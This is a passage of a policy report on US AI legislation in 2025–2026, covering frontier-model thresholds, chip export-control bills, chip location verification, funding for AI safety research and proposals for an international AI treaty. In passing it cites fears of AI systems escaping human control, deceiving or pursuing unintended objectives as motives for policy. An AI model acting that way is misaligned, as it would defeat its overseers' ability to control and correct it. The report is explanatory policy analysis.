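Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill to license auditors of AI companies, as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists six sponsors, three from each party, and referrals to two House committees. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office puts the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. The total includes both the original training run and later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by postponing part of the training.

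The bill covers developers based on their computing power, but the heavier duties, including registration, depend on revenue and AI spending. In their announcement, from Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors defend the link to spending as a way to spare smaller innovators. Large developers register through a disclosure statement that does not cover chips or planned training runs, so officials would learn who the frontier developers are but not what they are about to build. Bengio's proposal to register models is therefore "sponsored in weaker form".

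Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary who would run the scheme must also review the bill's threshold at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". This rule is odd because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill does not allow the Under Secretary to lower it.

### Export control asks about the buyer

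Domestic oversight covers who trains which models in the United States, while export controls cover who abroad may have the chips. If a California company trains a model with 10^27 operations, that concerns domestic regulators rather than export officials. If a retailer in Shenzhen wants 500 advanced chips for a system that recommends shoes, the sale may need an export licence even though nobody will use the chips to build a frontier model.

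The Commerce Department imposed sweeping limits on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, nine months before Russell and Bengio testified at the Senate's AI hearings. For several years both parties broadly supported the policy, which aimed to slow China's military and its AI industry.

Trump's second administration changed course. As Khawam recounts, in April 2025 it announced a ban on sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the existing limits, then reversed the ban within months. In December it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200. A January 2026 rule had the government review each licence application for such chips individually instead of presuming it would be denied, and capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales. Khawam puts the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were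 expected to produce in 2026.

At the speed assumed earlier, which is roughly that of the H200, 900,000 chips working together would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three days. No cluster that large would run so efficiently, but the calculation shows why members of Congress took an interest. Actual sales have been small. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

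The administration, through its AI adviser David Sacks, argued that China will build AI with or without American chips. It said that selling China chips would earn the United States money and preserve some leverage, while a ban would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. This argument depends on how soon those chipmakers could replace American supply. Khawam cites evidence that they lag in quality and quantity, and that Chinese AI scientists see the shortage of compute as their main constraint. While the shortage lasts, each exported chip adds to what China can train, so the administration's argument is weaker in the short term than in the long term.

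### The export bills

The House and Senate have considered at least seven bills on the subject since 2025. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes several of them.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Sen. Tom Cotton (R-Ark.), Rep. Bill Huizenga (R-Mich.) | Require location checks on exported AI chips | House committee, 42–0; in the planned defense package |
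| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R-Fla.), Sen. Jim Banks (R-Ind.) | Ban sales of the best chips to China for a period; let Congress review others | House committee, 42–2; in the planned defense package |
| MATCH Act | Rep. Michael Baumgartner (R-Wash.), Sens. Pete Ricketts (R-Neb.) and Andy Kim (D-N.J.) | Keep chipmaking machines from China, including those made by allies | House committee; in the planned defense package |
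| GAIN AI Act | Banks, Rep. John Moolenaar (R-Mich.) | Give American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern | Senate passed it within a defense bill in October 2025; negotiators then dropped it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Rep. Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.) | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet | House passed it in January 2026, 369–22 |
| RESTRICT Act | Rep. Gregory Meeks (D-N.Y.) | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern | Introduced |
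| S. 321 | Hawley | Ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it | Introduced |

The Remote Access Security Act addresses a weakness in controls on physical goods. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre and use it from Beijing. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended.

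The AI OVERWATCH Act is modeled on the process Congress uses to review arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing a chip such as the H200 for China, and Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales over 50 years, and that none has ultimately stopped a sale. Congress influences arms sales mainly at an earlier stage, when the State Department consults the committees informally and usually waits if a senior member objects.

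The bill would require the department to refuse exports of chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's Blackwell line. The department would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the lower limits, to stop companies from designing a new product just under the ban. In the committee's version, the ban on the most powerful chips lasted two years. Roll Call (2026) reported that Mast based that version partly on technical advice from the administration, although Sacks had endorsed a description of the bill as an attack on the president's authority.

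### The defense bill

In 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of that year's defense authorization bill, but the final text left it out after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. In July 2026, Banks and other senators tried the same route again. They secured places for the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a committee's leaders add to a bill together.

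The Senate then put off the defense bill until after the elections. Trade groups for the chip and AI industries urged congressional leaders to remove Cotton's bill, arguing that it would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Roll Call noted that Anthropic did not join the industry's campaign. China's embassy also objected, warning of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

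On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. Faisal reported that the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, which is shorter than in the committee's version. Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package on 7 December, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, the three bills could still fail, as the GAIN AI Act did.

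### How a chip can report where it is

Of all these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) comes closest to the scientists' idea of registering hardware. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced chip have a way of verifying its location before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

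One method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Using several such computers can narrow the area further. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because that would require a faster signal.

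The House Rules Committee's draft amendment from July, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists this method alongside cheaper options, such as regular inspections and certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

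Critics object on technical as well as commercial grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a location check could create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The risk depends on the design, which the bill leaves to the department. A chip that only answers a timing message gives an attacker less to work with than one that accepts outside commands. The bill does require the department to study whether any additional mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

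Knowing a chip's location does not show how it is being used. A chip in an approved data centre in Dubai could be training a frontier model or sorting photographs. The bill therefore also requires a study of "workload verification", which means checking what kind of calculation a chip is doing. Officials would need the same tool to oversee domestic training runs without relying on developers' own reports, and so would inspectors under an international agreement.

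### Did oversight become export control?

There is a reasonable case that oversight of computing power moved into export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also wrote the proposed reporting rule of 2024. Biden's order addressed foreign use of computing power as well as domestic reporting. It told the department to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2025 the bureau issued a worldwide export rule that applied to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the reporting duty. When Trump revoked the order a few days later, the bureau lost the domestic part of this work but kept export controls, which rested on a statute.

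Some members of Congress work on both AI safety and export controls. The cosponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act include Obernolte, who leads the FRONTIER Act, and Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu, according to BillTrack50. Hawley introduced S. 321 eight months before S. 2938. Banks has joined Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on a bill that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they agree to delay a dangerous model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has campaigned for binding safety standards, as a supporter of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

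Bengio's testimony linked to a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit on how governments could enforce rules about large training runs. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of a model's weights so that inspectors could check how a developer had trained it. He also proposed that governments track the chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The Chip Security Act includes tracking for chips abroad and orders a study of something like Shavit's method for checking training.

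But the sponsors of the export bills have clearly stated their own purposes for this shared tool. The Office of Sen. Cotton presents location checks as a way to expand access to American technology without compromising national security. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026), the senator speaks of a race with the Chinese Communist Party and "continued American AI dominance". Scott opened the December hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). None of these statements mentions an AI system escaping human control, the danger that led Bengio to want compute registered.

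The AI OVERWATCH Act would speed up some AI development. It would relax licensing for American cloud companies that install chips in friendly countries, and it calls for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". One can defend export controls on safety grounds, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, and limiting China's chips weakens the argument that domestic rules would let it win the race. But this defense depends on someone using the lead to be careful, which the export bills don't require.

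The legislative history also suggests two separate policies. Chip controls existed before the hearings. Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework put a licensing regime under one heading and export controls on AI models and hardware for China and other adversaries under another, so the two senators treated them as separate measures from the start. Export bills have mostly gone to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, and frontier bills mostly to Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and House Science. Cotton, Mast, Banks and Ricketts, who with Baumgartner and Kim lead the three bills in the defense package, introduced neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act.

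Members do not appear to have converted a safety proposal into a China policy. If they had, some early version of a chip bill should contain a duty for American developers that later versions lack, but the Chip Security Act had none when Cotton introduced it. The domestic duty ended separately, when a new president revoked the executive order it depended on. Export control advanced because it had support in both parties, backing from powerful committees and a defense bill it could be attached to. It was also popular with the public. IANS cites a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

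The export controls are better described as a separate China policy that advanced while the safety proposal stalled, although they may create tools that a safety law could use. The chip bills resemble Amodei's advice more than that of the other witnesses on 25 July 2023. He had asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips.

One bill joins the two ideas. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law requiring federal approval of AI products before release and protections for workers and communities. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable policies. The export ban would press other countries to adopt safety rules, much as Bengio hoped trade barriers would.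 Steptoe's tracker listed the bill as introduced in August 2026, with no further action.

Under the Chip Security Act as Cotton introduced it, the Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and user of every advanced AI chip exported to Malaysia, but it would have no such record for chips in Texas.

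## Public money for AI safety research

All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing asked for public money for AI safety research, which would restrict nobody, unlike licences, red lines, shutdown powers and compute oversight. Russell expected research to lead eventually to AI that engineers could prove safe. A law could then require such AI, so the research might produce the safety test that the licensing bills lacked. As of August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective list of federal AI legislation deals with intimate images published without consent, not research funding.

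### What Russell and Bengio wanted to fund

Russell told senators that foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research, including part of the National Science Foundation's own programme. He described four lines of work on systems that are safe by design:

- Some systems learn what people want, for example from human ratings of their answers.
- "Formal oracles" may reason only in ways that mathematicians have proved sound, so they cannot deceive or give wrong answers.
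- "Well-founded" systems consist of parts with known properties, from which an engineer can work out how the whole will behave.
- Formal methods, an established field of computer science, produce proofs that software meets its specification. Russell thought AI researchers used them far too little.

Neither Russell nor Bengio named a sum, but Bengio wanted investment comparable to that in the space programme or the development of nuclear technologies. The Apollo moon programme alone cost about $25 billion, unadjusted for inflation. Bengio pointed to Britain's AI task force, which had started with £100 million, as a good way to begin.

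Bengio wanted research on safety and governance to be open to everyone, while some of the work on countermeasures against rogue AI would be classified. He preferred to have the countermeasures developed by independent, non-profit laboratories in several countries rather than one large centre, because the laboratories would pursue different ideas and the network would be harder to disable.

### Four kinds of spending

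A bill can authorise a large sum for AI research without paying for anything that Russell or Bengio requested. Four kinds of spending are easy to confuse:

- Safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or to detect and contain them when they do not.
- General AI research makes systems more capable or finds new uses for them.
- Shared computing gives researchers chips, data and models that a university could not afford.
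- Government testing pays officials to examine the models that companies have built.

Public money can pay for AI safety research, work on more capable systems, public testing facilities or the government's own tests. The difference between safety and capability research matters most here. Bengio wanted spending on safety to catch up with spending on capability, and money for general AI research could widen the gap. In May 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development of all kinds.

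### The National Science Foundation's programme

The programme that Russell thought too small was NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million, split equally between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

NSF's partners were the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, leaving taxpayers to pay about $15 million, or $7.5 million a year. The programme followed a year of negotiation, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. The announcement called Open Philanthropy's support "essential".

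NSF required applicants to state exactly what safety meant for their system and how they would show that the system achieved it. A project that only made a system more accurate did not qualify, even if fewer errors would make the system safer. The failures that NSF wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what Bengio called misalignment. NSF excluded research on defending systems against deliberate attackers.

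In its first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. More than half dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that act in the physical world. At the University of Virginia, for example, researchers would test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail. Only two projects were explicitly about systems that generate text or other content. In one of them, Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. That project came closest to addressing the dangers that Russell and Bengio had described to the Senate.

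The last deadline for applications was 16 January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. In February 2025 researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania for an NSF workshop on safe AI. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists participants from dozens of institutions, so the programme had made some progress towards its aim of building a research community. But NSF had planned only two years of grants, so the programme could end without anyone deciding to cancel it.

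### Authorised and appropriated money

When Congress authorises a sum for a programme, the appropriation that supplies the money can be much smaller. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, less than NSF had received the year before.

Members find it easier to authorise money than to appropriate it, because an authorisation takes nothing away from other programmes, whereas appropriators have to divide a limited total. A large authorisation is therefore weak evidence that Congress will provide the money.

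The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 57 per cent, to $3.9 billion. In January 2026, Congress instead appropriated $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before. Reviving the safety programme at its old size of $10 million a year would have taken about 0.1 per cent of that amount.

### Shared computing

The CREATE AI Act would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and training for researchers. Members introduced it in the same week as the July 2023 hearing. A federal task force had already recommended the resource that January and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in 2025. NSF has run a pilot of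 the resource since January 2024, with help from other agencies and from companies.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a version of the resource in their June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profit institutions could use it, and so could small, young companies.

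The draft's most useful provision for safety researchers would require the managers to reserve "a significant percentage" of each year's computing power for projects that focus mainly on AI safety and security or on other topics in the public interest. If demand exceeded supply, the managers would have to consider giving such projects priority. However, the draft does not define "a significant percentage", and a project on crop diseases might count as being in the public interest, so the managers could meet the requirement without giving safety researchers much computing power.

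The draft also authorises no specific sum for the resource. Its funding clause only lets the resource accept donations of money, services and property from private companies. The task force's estimate comes to more than $430 million a year. The most likely donors of computing on that scale are the companies whose models safety researchers want to study, and a company could reduce its donation if it disliked the results.

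### The $300 million for CAISI

The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, or $300 million over three years, mainly for testing, standards and supervision. The money would cover 27 listed duties as well as the draft's rules on company disclosures and audits. CAISI would evaluate American and foreign models, write voluntary security standards, license auditors, help people detect machine-made content, and help draw up a list of occupations for which workers should train.

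One of the 27 duties is to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. CAISI could do important safety research as part of this duty, and it could pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns. But the section creates no grants for outside researchers, so a university laboratory could not apply for a share of the $300 million.

The Commerce Department chose to create CAISI in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. A Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025, and another could close it without asking Congress. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee each approved a bill to establish the institute in law, but neither bill reached a vote of the full chamber. The 2026 draft would also establish CAISI in law, but that section would expire three years after enactment.

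In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute. The draft would authorise ten times as much each year, but appropriators could still provide $10 million or nothing. The draft would partly protect CAISI from this by letting it charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers and spend the income without waiting for an appropriation. The fees could not exceed the cost of CAISI's work under the draft. Since that work includes research, the developers could pay for some government research into the risks of their own models.

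### Prizes, education and testbeds

The draft would also set up a federal prize competition for AI research. Its 14 suggested priorities include several safety topics, such as keeping AI systems under control, preventing their misuse, and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal calculations mean. The list also includes ship navigation, wireless networks and the detection of fentanyl at the border. The White House science office would choose among the priorities and could leave out safety. The section authorises no specific sum.

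Prizes are a poor substitute for grants in this field. A prize rewards a team that has already succeeded, but a university has to pay its researchers while they work. Organisers also need a clear way to recognise the winner, which is easier for a more efficient chip than for a proof that an AI system will stay under control. The draft would have the Comptroller General study whether grants or contracts would have produced the same results.

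Most of the NSF grants described in the summary from Rep. Trahan's office are for education and training. They would support scholarships, AI lessons in schools, and centres at community colleges. Another programme would help universities outside the top 100 in federal research spending expand their work on AI. The draft would also create a testbed programme where government laboratories and companies could evaluate AI systems. It would come under the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body.

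| Programme | Main purpose | Sum authorised | Money provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safety research | No separate authorisation | $20 million planned for 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from a donor |
| National AI Research Resource | Shared computing | None named in the 2026 draft | Pilot supported by agencies and companies |
| CAISI | Government testing and standards | $300 million over three years in the 2026 draft | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
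| Prize competition | General AI research, with some safety topics | None named in the 2026 draft | None |

Russell's request counts as "sponsored in weaker form" on the scale of outcomes because the CREATE AI Act would give safety researchers access to computing but would not pay their salaries. The 2026 draft does not affect the rating because nobody has introduced it. Bengio's network of countermeasure laboratories counts as "vanished" because none of these bills would create anything like it.

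### Safety research as national security

The closest successor to NSF's safety programme came from the executive branch. In June 2026, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, announced AI Forge. The programme will pay university teams to work on 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA (2026) traces it to a single sentence in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

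The section on control includes groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is close to Russell's main concern. But the programme's organisers drew up the challenges with AI companies and with officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and they justify the work as a contribution to national security.

DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives the terms in *About AI Forge*. In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, excluding computing power, and last 12 months. NSF's earlier programme also allowed up to $1.5 million, but for a project of up to four years. A university may submit only one proposal per cycle, and only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. In August 2026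 the website still showed no active projects.

The short awards suit some problems better than others. A team could probably build a better tool for monitoring an existing model within a year, but Russell's well-founded systems would require new designs, and he expected that work to take much longer. The organisers plan to revise the challenges every six months, which will help them keep up with the technology but could make it harder for a university to build a long-term research group.

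### Why the least controversial request produced so little

Budget pressure only partly explains why the programme was so short. NSF's budget fell by about 8 per cent in 2024, which may have discouraged a third year of safety grants. But the programme's last deadline passed a year before the Trump administration took office, so the administration's proposed cuts cannot be the reason. Congress then rejected most of those cuts. It could have afforded another $10 million a year for safety research if enough members had made it a priority.

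Doubt about what counts as safety research is a weaker explanation, although the boundary does move. NSF excluded defence against attackers in 2023, and AI Forge made it one of three main subjects in 2026. But NSF still wrote a definition that ruled projects in and out, and the Great American AI Act draft defines interpretability in enough detail to cover the causes of deceptive behaviour. The harder problem is that a broad definition lets money go to useful work that has little to do with the dangers that worried the witnesses. Most of NSF's first awards went to such work.

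Private funding would leave gaps in AI safety research, although members might think that AI companies can pay for it themselves. The companies have the money and the best access to their own models, but, as NSF said when it announced AI Forge, private industry neglects many important problems because they have no immediate commercial use. A company also has little reason to publish research showing that its product should not be on sale. Even so, the government has repeatedly relied on private money, including Open Philanthropy's $5 million and the donations that would support the research resource.

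The record best supports the explanation that safety research became a small part of programmes for competitiveness and national security. The first stated purpose of the draft's prize competition is to speed up AI development. The draft would also let three agencies start related investment programmes, but each investment would have to benefit American industry and economic competitiveness. An interpretability project could meet those conditions if it led to a product, but research showing that a profitable kind of AI was unsafe would have more difficulty.

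The way Congress works probably made this more likely. NSF did not need a new law to start its safety programme, so a member who wanted more such research had no obvious bill to sponsor. The member could have helped by persuading appropriators to reserve money for it each year, but that attracts less attention than a bill on chips or chatbots. Few people opposed the research, but no large industry stood to gain from it.

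Another difficulty with Bengio's proposed laboratories was that Congress would have had to pay for partly classified work at institutions that the American government did not control.

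## An international body or treaty on AI safety

Bengio's network of countermeasure laboratories was part of a larger international plan. He, Russell and Marcus thought national laws would not be enough. Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, and the international provisions that have advanced furthest there concern a coalition of friendly countries to promote technical standards, rather than a safety body or treaty. The American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

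### What the witnesses proposed

Bengio called for a worldwide treaty on AI safety, governance and countermeasures, supported by a United Nations agency "akin to the IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency he proposed would set common rules on access to powerful systems, defences against cyberattack, safety restrictions and fairness. He expected countries with different cultures to disagree about values, but thought the danger of rogue AI justified a treaty open to all of them.

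National regulators would enforce the global minimum standards, and countries that ignored them would face commercial barriers. Bengio's testimony linked to a paper by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues that describes one way to do this. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, as having adequate oversight. Members could then refuse to buy products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets aviation safety standards, and the United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of them.

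Russell was less specific. He complained that the many international discussions already under way had "no clear mandate to reach a global agreement" among all the major parties. He wanted a coordinating body, but left open whether it should resemble the IAEA, ICAO or the International Maritime Organization. The choice matters a lot because the IAEA has its own inspectors, while the aviation and shipping bodies rely mainly on national authorities to enforce their standards.

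Russell also described a possible research organisation comparable to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund together. It could fund and coordinate safety research and spread the results without needing a central laboratory. Marcus had told the Senate in May 2023 that the world might need a neutral research centre like CERN, as well as an international agency. At the same hearing, Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent.

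### Four kinds of cooperation

"International cooperation" on AI can mean arrangements of very different strength.

| Arrangement | Members | What members do | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Any country that joins | Follow agreed rules, sometimes under inspection | Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified |
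| Standards alliance | Friendly governments | Promote technical standards that companies may adopt | The coalition proposed in a 2024 Senate bill |
| Network of testing institutes | Government bodies that test AI models | Share methods and run joint tests | The network of AI safety institutes formed in 2024 |
| Bilateral talks | The United States and China | Exchange information and make promises | The incident channel agreed in September 2026 |

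If a Chinese company lost control of a model, an IAEA-style treaty could give inspectors the right to examine what had happened. A standards alliance without China would have no authority over the company, and a network of institutes could help only with access to the model. A bilateral channel might bring an early warning if Chinese officials chose to give one.

### What Congress can do

Under the Constitution, the president negotiates treaties, and two thirds of the senators present must consent to them. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The House does not vote on treaties, but both chambers would probably have to pass a law before a treaty's rules applied to American AI companies. Presidents can also make executive agreements without the Senate's consent, though later presidents can usually abandon them.

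Members of Congress who want a treaty can direct the president to seek one, fund the effort, or pass a resolution urging it. A bill can make it national policy to seek an agreement, but presidents claim control over negotiations, and a court is unlikely to order a president to negotiate. Congress has more power over money, which it can also use to prevent cooperation. Since 2011, spending laws have barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. A resolution urging the president to act has no legal force, but it can show how the Senate would vote on a treaty. In 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set new limits only for developed countries, and President Bill Clinton never sent them the Kyoto Protocol.

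### The standards coalition

The most successful international provision was in S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in April 2024 with eight cosponsors, four of them Republicans. The bill would have established the AI Safety Institute in law and had it work with its counterparts abroad on research and testing standards.

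The bill also directed officials to seek an international coalition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* described this as an alliance of the most technologically advanced "like-minded democracies" to cooperate on innovation and standards. On 31 July 2024, the committee approved a substitute text that dropped a section requiring support for research collaborations with other countries. That section was the closest the bill came to Russell's research organisation. Cantwell formally reported the bill to the Senate on 18 December, and it expired 16 days later without a floor vote.

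On the same July day, the committee approved a bill by Mark Warner and Marsha Blackburn to strengthen America's role in setting standards for AI and other new technologies. *Bill seeks to make U.S. leader in setting international standards for AI* (Barnabi, 2024) describes the bill as a response to growing Chinese influence.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, proposes the coalition again in very similar words. It puts the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's standards officials in charge. They would seek alliances to support standards that private companies develop, encourage international standards organisations to adopt American standards, and promote approaches to AI governance that "counter influence from foreign adversaries". They would also share ways to protect AI models from hackers and cooperate on research.

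Both texts exclude China until the United States Trade Representative finds that China has kept the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Officials would then have to report to Congress on national security, human rights and whether they could monitor China's commitments. The trade condition is unrelated to AI safety, so China could adopt strict rules for frontier models and still remain outside the coalition because of a dispute over industrial subsidies.

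The coalition therefore can't be the agreement among all major parties that Russell wanted. Both texts require a country to have "safety standards" before it joins. The work could still help a later treaty, because inspectors would need agreed ways to test a model.

### Calls for an agreement in 2026

Support for a deal with China grew before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. On 14 September, Senator Bernie Sanders urged President Trump to seek a "comprehensive" AI treaty, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Sanders compared such a treaty to the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s.

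Nine days later, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter, which also asked for human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" that both sides were complying. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that all 17 were Democrats and that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

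These were letters and statements. A search found no resolution from 2025 or 2026 in which either chamber urged an international agreement on advanced AI.

On the day of the senators' letter, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that goes further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields or could destroy humanity, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements on the ban, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* adds that American policy would include export controls and coordination with allies.

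The bill's domestic provisions are stronger than any licensing bill's from 2024 to July 2026, because developers would need the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. Roll Call reported that the bill did not yet have a number. Once introduced, it would move the proposals for a licence and a new agency up to "sponsored intact" on the scale of outcomes.

The treaty is rated "sponsored in weaker form". The Sanders-Casar bill would seek a ban on one kind of AI, while Bengio's treaty would set safety rules for powerful systems in general. The rating would be the same even if the Sanders-Casar bill has not been introduced, because Sanders's earlier bill for a moratorium on data centres already uses export bans to press other countries to adopt safety laws. The UN agency and the research organisation modelled on CERN are both rated "vanished".

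### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Russell had hoped that governments would outline an agreement before a summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was planning for late 2023. At that summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. The declaration created no agency or binding rules. Governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, and Bengio became its chair.

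The network of testing institutes grew out of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten founding members, which included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, met in San Francisco that November. In their first joint exercise, they tested one of Meta's models on general knowledge, whether it made up facts, and how well it performed in several languages. The exercise was useful practice in making results comparable across countries, but the members did not test for the loss of control that worried Bengio.

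American policy changed in 2025. At the Paris summit in February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the administration rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. The network of institutes later removed "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done when it became CAISI. China had proposed its own international AI organisation.

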